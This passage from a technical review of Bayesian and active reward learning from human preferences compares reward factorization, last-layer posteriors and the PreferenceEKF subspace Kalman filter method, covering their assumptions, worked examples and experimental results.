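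Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each answered 15 chosen questions and then compared 15 personalised responses with standard ones from GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

This is good evidence that 15 answers can be useful, but some of the gain may not come from personalisation. To personalise a response, the system had GPT-4o revise the standard one in several random styles, then picked the revision that best fitted the user's coefficients. Comparing that revision with a randomly chosen one would have separated the effect of the coefficients from the effect of revising.

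Two other methods are similar. *LoRe* (2025) keeps its base rewards fixed and fits a new user's weights from a few comparisons. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so it can represent a dislike only if a base reward already penalizes what the user dislikes. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) adapts to a new user with a few dozen ranked pairs.

### Errors in the frozen features

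A last-layer posterior describes uncertainty about the weights, assuming the features are right. If two responses have the same features, their feature difference ψ is zero, and so is the variance ψᵀH⁻¹ψ, whatever the person thinks of the responses. The learner then predicts with complete certainty that the person is indifferent, and assigns no value to asking about the pair.

Suppose we use the frozen speed network for a new passenger whose favourite speed is 0.7. The network's reward can change direction only at a speed of 0.5. The passenger chooses 0.7 over both 0.5 and 0.9, but these answers cancel, just as answers favouring moderate speeds did under a linear reward. The posterior concentrates on a flat reward above 0.5, as if the passenger didn't mind how fast the car goes in that range. Retraining the whole network could move the bend to 0.7, but the last-layer posterior doesn't show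 that this is needed.

Something like this may have happened in the volunteer study. Some participants nearly always preferred the personalised responses, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues had learned their base rewards from simulated users with preferences about seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour. They suggest that these attributes were too few to cover what the indifferent participants cared about.

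Random features don't necessarily represent the model's own uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses random features and random last-layer weights, but only the weights represent that uncertainty. The randomness in the features represents ambiguity in people's preferences.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead calculates how large an error in the features a decision can tolerate. Suppose a response's reward exceeds the average by A, and the last-layer weights have length ‖w‖. An error in the features smaller than A/‖w‖ can't make the response look worse than average. With A = 2 and ‖w‖ = 4, the limit is 0.5. This identifies fragile decisions but doesn't estimate how large the actual error is.

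Bayesian REX also uses the same ranking twice. The ranking first helps train the features, and the sampler then treats those features as known and reuses the ranking as evidence about the weights. This probably makes the posterior too narrow. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler explores the posterior quickly and the preferences are accurate. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

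### Where the data went

Fifteen answers from a new user are enough for reward factorization partly because the system has already learned from many other users. In the volunteer study, the base rewards were learned from 8,400 preferences, 100 from each of 84 simulated users. For a larger experiment based on survey profiles of 1,500 real people, Shenfeld and colleagues generated about 110,000 preferences. A language model supplied the answers in both cases, so the method saved human effort by simulating people's answers as well as by sharing data between users.

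Sharing can still reduce the total number of answers if there are enough users. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that a separate reward model for each user needs about 25 times as many answers, and more than 500 for full performance. If factorization needs 20 answers where a separate model needs 500, each new user gives 480 fewer answers, which offsets the 110,000 shared answers after about 230 users. This rough estimate assumes that the base rewards suit the new users.

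*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* proves a bound on the reward model's error that depends on both the number of people and the number of answers. Even a million answers from people with similar tastes may not produce a feature needed to model someone whose tastes differ.

Besides the shared answers, LoRe relies on the data that its pretrained reward model was trained on. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that LoRe builds its base rewards from that model's embedding. The base rewards are linear combinations of the numbers in the embedding, so they can't recover a distinction that the embedding leaves out.

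Bayesian REX is the exception, because its features and posterior came from the same twelve demonstrations. Instead of additional human answers, it used thousands of unlabelled frames and their accompanying actions. This approach is better suited to a robot that can easily record its own behaviour, but the Atari results suggest that the method still needs some preferences to learn which features matter.

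Reward factorization also needs several people to judge the same pairs of responses, and Shenfeld and colleagues say most available datasets don't have this overlap. They had to add simulated answers even to a dataset of real preferences from 1,500 people, because its design prevented users from seeing the same prompts.

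## Bayesian inference in a small subspace of the network

Unlike last-layer inference, subspace inference lets all the layers of a network vary, but only along a limited number of directions, which keeps the posterior small enough to compute. Zhou and Biyik apply it to reward learning in a method called PreferenceEKF. The method is an attempt to overcome the limit that Biyik had described in his 2022 thesis.

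### How 200 coordinates set every weight

PreferenceEKF computes the network's full list of parameters, θ, from a much shorter list, z:

θ = θ* + A z.

Here θ* is a starting network, z has 200 coordinates, and the projection matrix A has one column for each coordinate. The reward networks in the main experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units, like the walking robot's network, so each column has about 5,377 entries. Changing one coordinate moves all the parameters at once in fixed proportions, so the learner only needs a posterior over the 200 coordinates.

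The method goes through these steps:

1. Train the network by gradient descent on eight answered queries, for 420 steps.
2. Discard the first 20 parameter settings along the way and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200 snapshots.
3. Find the main directions of the snapshots with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, and use them as the columns of A. Use the last setting as θ*.
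4. Start with a normal distribution over z, with mean zero and variance 0.07 in each coordinate.
5. Draw 100 samples of z, turn each into a network, and pick the query with the highest information gain from a pool of 150,000.
6. Update the distribution with the person's answer and return to step 5.

The covariance matrix of z has 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries, while the full network's has about 29 million. The method also has to store A, which has over a million entries, but never has to invert it.

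The approach assumes that the subspace contains a good network. Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy (2021), in *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits*, developed it for problems such as recommending films. They reduced networks with about a million parameters to around a hundred coordinates and matched or sometimes exceeded the full networks' performance. Directions from the training path usually worked much better than random ones, especially when the subspace had few dimensions.

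Eight comparisons, however, are very little data for building a subspace. Every training step follows their gradients, so if those gradients never changed direction, the whole path would need only eight dimensions. The gradients do change direction as the parameters change, but probably slowly, so many of the 200 directions may reflect small variations in the path and not much about the task. This would fit Zhou and Biyik's finding that random directions come to perform as well as the training path, and can outperform it, as the subspace grows. When they removed the starter data and used random directions, PreferenceEKF still did better than the other methods, which also had no starter data.

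### The update after each answer

An extended Kalman filter is an algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, such as a vehicle's position from radar readings. Here the hidden quantity is z and each answer is a measurement. The filter keeps a mean μ and a covariance Σ. Before each answer it adds 0.0001 to the variance of every coordinate, which helps to prevent overfitting. Let p be the probability that the network at μ gives to trajectory A, and let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. The update is then

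H = p(1 − p) × gradient of [R(A) − R(B)] with respect to z

S = HΣHᵀ + V

K = ΣHᵀ / S

μ ← μ + K(y − p)

Σ ← Σ − K S Kᵀ.

S is the predicted variance of the answer, and K, the Kalman gain, is how far each coordinate moves per unit of prediction error y − p. The update uses only the latest answer, so the learner doesn't have to retrain on earlier ones.

The filter makes two approximations. First, it replaces the predicted probability, a curved function of z, with a straight line of slope H at the current mean, which linearises both the network and the Bradley–Terry formula. Second, it treats the answer as p plus normally distributed noise with a constant variance, V = 0.07. A real answer is either 0 or 1, and its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%.

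Suppose the subspace has one coordinate, with variance 0.07, and the reward difference rises by 4 per unit of that coordinate. If p is 50%, then H = 0.25 × 4 = 1, S = 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14 and K = 0.5. When the person picks A, the mean moves by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the reward difference rises by 1. The table compares the filter's new prediction with the prediction at the peak of the exact Bradley–Terry posterior.

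| Prediction for A before the answer | Answer | Filter | Exact posterior peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | 73% | 61% |
| 99% | B | 98.8% | 97.1% |

The filter updates too much on the first answer and barely updates on the second. Relative to Bayes' rule, it weights an answer in proportion to p(1 − p), so an answer to a 50% query counts about 25 times as much as an answer to a 99% query. A network that is confidently wrong will therefore need many answers to correct it, although the weak updates also protect it from mistaken answers. Zhou and Biyik describe the strong updates under uncertainty as sensible. They repeat the linearisation five times per answer, which changes the figures in this example by less than two points. Duran-Martin and colleagues note that the filter has a more general form for other kinds of data. That form could use the correct variance for yes-or-no answers.

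Zhou and Biyik found that the results also depend on three settings chosen in advance: the initial variance, V, and the small variance added before each answer. With a large initial variance and a small V, predictions on test queries improved for a few answers and then steadily got worse. With a small initial variance and a large V, they barely improved. Researchers can try many settings in simulation, but a person who gives 60 answers in total can't supply a new set for each setting.

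### Sixty queries on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets of simulated control tasks in which robots walk and run, a robot hand twirls a pen, and a ball must navigate a maze. Each run used the eight starter answers and 60 queries about pairs of 50-step trajectories, and they repeated the test with 12 random seeds. A program gave the answers based on the task's true reward and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong.

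They compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and MCMC over the last layer. They tracked the log-likelihood of 3,000 test answers as queries came in and scored each run by the normalised area under that curve, so a run scored higher for learning early as well as for ending up accurate.

| Method | Gain from choosing queries by information gain instead of at random | PreferenceEKF's lead over it, both choosing queries |
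|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four other methods and was about level with last-layer MCMC. But choosing its queries hardly helped, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that the active version only matches the random one. Subtracting the averages suggests that PreferenceEKF with random queries would still beat the ensemble with chosen queries by about 0.04. Most of its advantage over the ensemble therefore comes from learning more from each answer rather than from choosing better queries.

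One reason may be that PreferenceEKF had less left to learn, since its predictions were often much better than the other methods' before the first of the 60 queries. Zhou and Biyik suspect that networks trained fully by gradient descent had overfitted the eight starter answers, while PreferenceEKF used gradient descent mainly to find the subspace. The acquisition function also mattered. Neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer MCMC did better than with random queries when Zhou and Biyik chose queries by disagreement between samples or by the entropy of the predicted answer.

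PreferenceEKF stayed ahead when every method used only five samples, so the number of samples doesn't explain the result. In a smaller test with three seeds, PreferenceEKF with five samples ended with an average log-likelihood of −0.22 per test answer, equivalent to giving each correct answer a probability of about 80%. An ensemble of five networks reached about 60%, and an ensemble of 100 reached 73%. The larger ensemble closed much of the gap but takes far more computation to train.

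### Run time

PreferenceEKF was about five times faster than the ensemble and more than 40 times faster than last-layer MCMC. With chosen queries, it took 12 minutes on average, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for MCMC. Over 60 queries, that is at most 12 seconds per query, which a person could reasonably wait.

Much of the difference arises because, after each answer, the other methods retrained on all the answers so far, and MCMC then ran another 520 iterations. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that this setup favours their method, PreferenceEKF, so they also cut the other methods' retraining to match its computing budget. The ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation then failed to fit the answers. Last-layer MCMC still fitted them well, but PreferenceEKF remained the fastest.

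It also slowed down less than the ensemble and dropout as Zhou and Biyik increased the number of samples to 150 and the network size to about two million parameters.

### Calibration and learned behaviour

Zhou and Biyik measured calibration with two scores. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across the ten bins of a standard calibration test. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual answer, so it also penalises well-calibrated but vague predictions. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error and the second-best Brier score, behind the ensemble with chosen queries.

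That comparison covered one walking task and three seeds. In diagrams that pool all 12 tasks, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC also look best calibrated. But neither score isolates epistemic uncertainty, and the small benefit from choosing queries gives little reason to think that PreferenceEKF estimates this uncertainty especially well.

The better predictions did not lead to better behaviour either. Zhou and Biyik used each learned reward to train policies from recorded trajectories, without further practice in the simulator. With chosen queries, all five methods produced policies of similar quality, about as good as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. This kind of training is a weak test of a reward, because a policy can do well by imitating the recordings when they already show expert behaviour. To check for this, Zhou and Biyik also trained policies with every reward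 set to zero. These did worse on most tasks, so the learned rewards were useful.

### Uncertainty outside the subspace

A subspace posterior can include changes to the hidden units, which a last-layer posterior holds fixed. In the two-unit network for a passenger who likes moderate speeds, this lets it move the bend in the reward from 0.5 to 0.7, as long as some combination of its directions changes the hidden units in the right way. Duran-Martin and colleagues found that subspace inference beat last-layer inference at recommending films and recognising handwritten digits. On films, adding a hidden layer made the last-layer method worse, which they attribute to overfitting in the layers without a posterior.

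However, PreferenceEKF treats the other 5,177 directions as known exactly. If the reward difference between two trajectories depends only on those directions, its gradient with respect to z is zero, so the query has no information gain. Frozen features cause the same problem, but it is harder to spot here because every weight in the network appears to vary.

If the prior variance is the same in all 5,377 directions, a random subspace of 200 directions captures on average 200/5,377, or 3.7%, of the variance in a reward difference, so the standard deviation is about a fifth of what it should be. Raising the initial variance would correct the average, but not the errors on queries that depend mostly on directions outside the subspace. If the subspace is built from the training path, the share of variance captured depends on the query. Trajectories that resemble the starter examples probably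 have gradients mostly inside the subspace, but unfamiliar ones may not, so the learner could be overconfident about the trajectories it most needs to ask about.

Which directions a subspace includes can matter more than how many it has. In *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019) used a small network to fit a curve to a few points. In a random ten-dimensional subspace around the trained network, the sampled curves were too similar to show greater uncertainty away from the data. A two-dimensional subspace did better because it contained a path between two separately trained networks, along which every network fitted the data well. PreferenceEKF builds its subspace from a single training run, so it may leave out a different reward function that a second run would have found.

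Izmailov and colleagues stress that the restricted network is a different model, not a shorter description of the original. Even an exact posterior over z could therefore be a poor estimate of the full network's uncertainty. They got better predictions from a five-dimensional subspace of an image classifier with 36 million parameters, but they had first trained the classifier on a large dataset, whereas PreferenceEKF starts from eight comparisons.

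They also found that the posterior becomes too narrow when there are many data points and few coordinates. PreferenceEKF has the opposite problem. After 60 answers, its posterior is still as wide as the prior in at least 140 of the 200 directions.

A different approximation keeps some uncertainty about every weight. The method in *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) stores a separate precision (the inverse of variance) for each parameter, plus a small number of directions that capture the strongest dependencies. When it drops a direction to save memory, it adds that direction's contribution to the separate precisions. The computation per answer grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With ten directions, the walking robot's network would need about 59,000 numbers, far fewer than the million in A. The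 method was tested on classification, regression and a simple decision problem, but not on human comparisons.

### Several people, images and larger models

In the only experiment with answers from people, Zhou and Biyik used comparisons pooled from several crowd workers. None of the five methods fitted these answers well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the workers had different preferences, which a posterior with a single peak can't capture. They suggest particle filters, which represent a distribution by samples and can follow several peaks.

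Allowing several peaks may not be enough. They can represent uncertainty about which reward function is right, but workers who disagree need separate rewards, as in reward factorization. The experiment also changed two things at once, replacing a program with people and one source of answers with many. The workers may instead have answered in ways the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe. A test with 60 answers from one person would help separate these explanations.

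Learning from images required a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. Zhou and Biyik used it to turn each frame into 512 numbers, which they averaged over the trajectory. They first trained the whole network on 150 initial comparisons, then froze the image part and ran the filter in a 500-dimensional subspace of the layers above it. PreferenceEKF did about as well as an ensemble across three tasks. But the initial set was more than twice the 60 queries used in the main experiments, and the posterior again excluded uncertainty about the features.

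Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of today's large language models. Memory is one obstacle, because with a billion parameters and 200 directions, A would have 200 billion entries and take up 800 gigabytes. For networks much larger than a million parameters, Duran-Martin and colleagues suggest a sparse random matrix, in which most entries are zero. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) instead freezes the language model, trains small matrices that it adds to the original weights, and applies the Laplace approximation to those matrices. But it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't test whether queries chosen using the posterior would be useful.

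### Choosing queries while training a language model

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin do choose queries for a language model in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (November 2025). Their Laplace posterior covers the whole last layer, and they update the model after every 200 answers. PreferenceEKF instead covers some directions in every layer and updates after each answer.

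For each prompt, the language model writes several responses. The learner draws a reward function from the posterior and takes the response that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival response by combining two scores. One is higher for stronger rivals, and the other is higher when the predicted preference between the two responses is more uncertain. A parameter α weights the two scores, from 0 for uncertainty alone to 1 for strength alone.

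They tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of the human. The table shows how often the learned reward predicted that reward model's preferences on new prompts. The first column of results averages three runs, and the second comes from a single run.

| How the learner chose responses | 1,400 answers | 3,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain rival (α = 0) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
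| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strongest rival (α = 1) | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Two responses at random | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every version beat random choice, but with 1,400 answers the gain was three or four points, and the random baseline's standard deviation across runs was two points. The gap was larger with 3,500 answers, but random choice did worse than with 1,400, which suggests that a single run is unreliable. The version that relied most on uncertainty gained the least from the extra answers. Cercola and colleagues explain that exploration becomes less useful once the model is fairly accurate, although all the accuracies were still below 64%.

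The posterior also omits uncertainty about nearly all of the roughly six million parameters that gradient descent adjusted in the last two layers.

They also compared the method with a Gaussian process on a standard mathematical test function, where a simulated user compared points by their value. With ten inputs, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the network completed all 4,000. The network scales better, but thousands of queries are far more than one person would answer.

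A further problem is that a learner choosing text comparisons by epistemic uncertainty alone tends to pick redundant ones, as Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Their method favours varied prompts as well as high uncertainty, and it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences.
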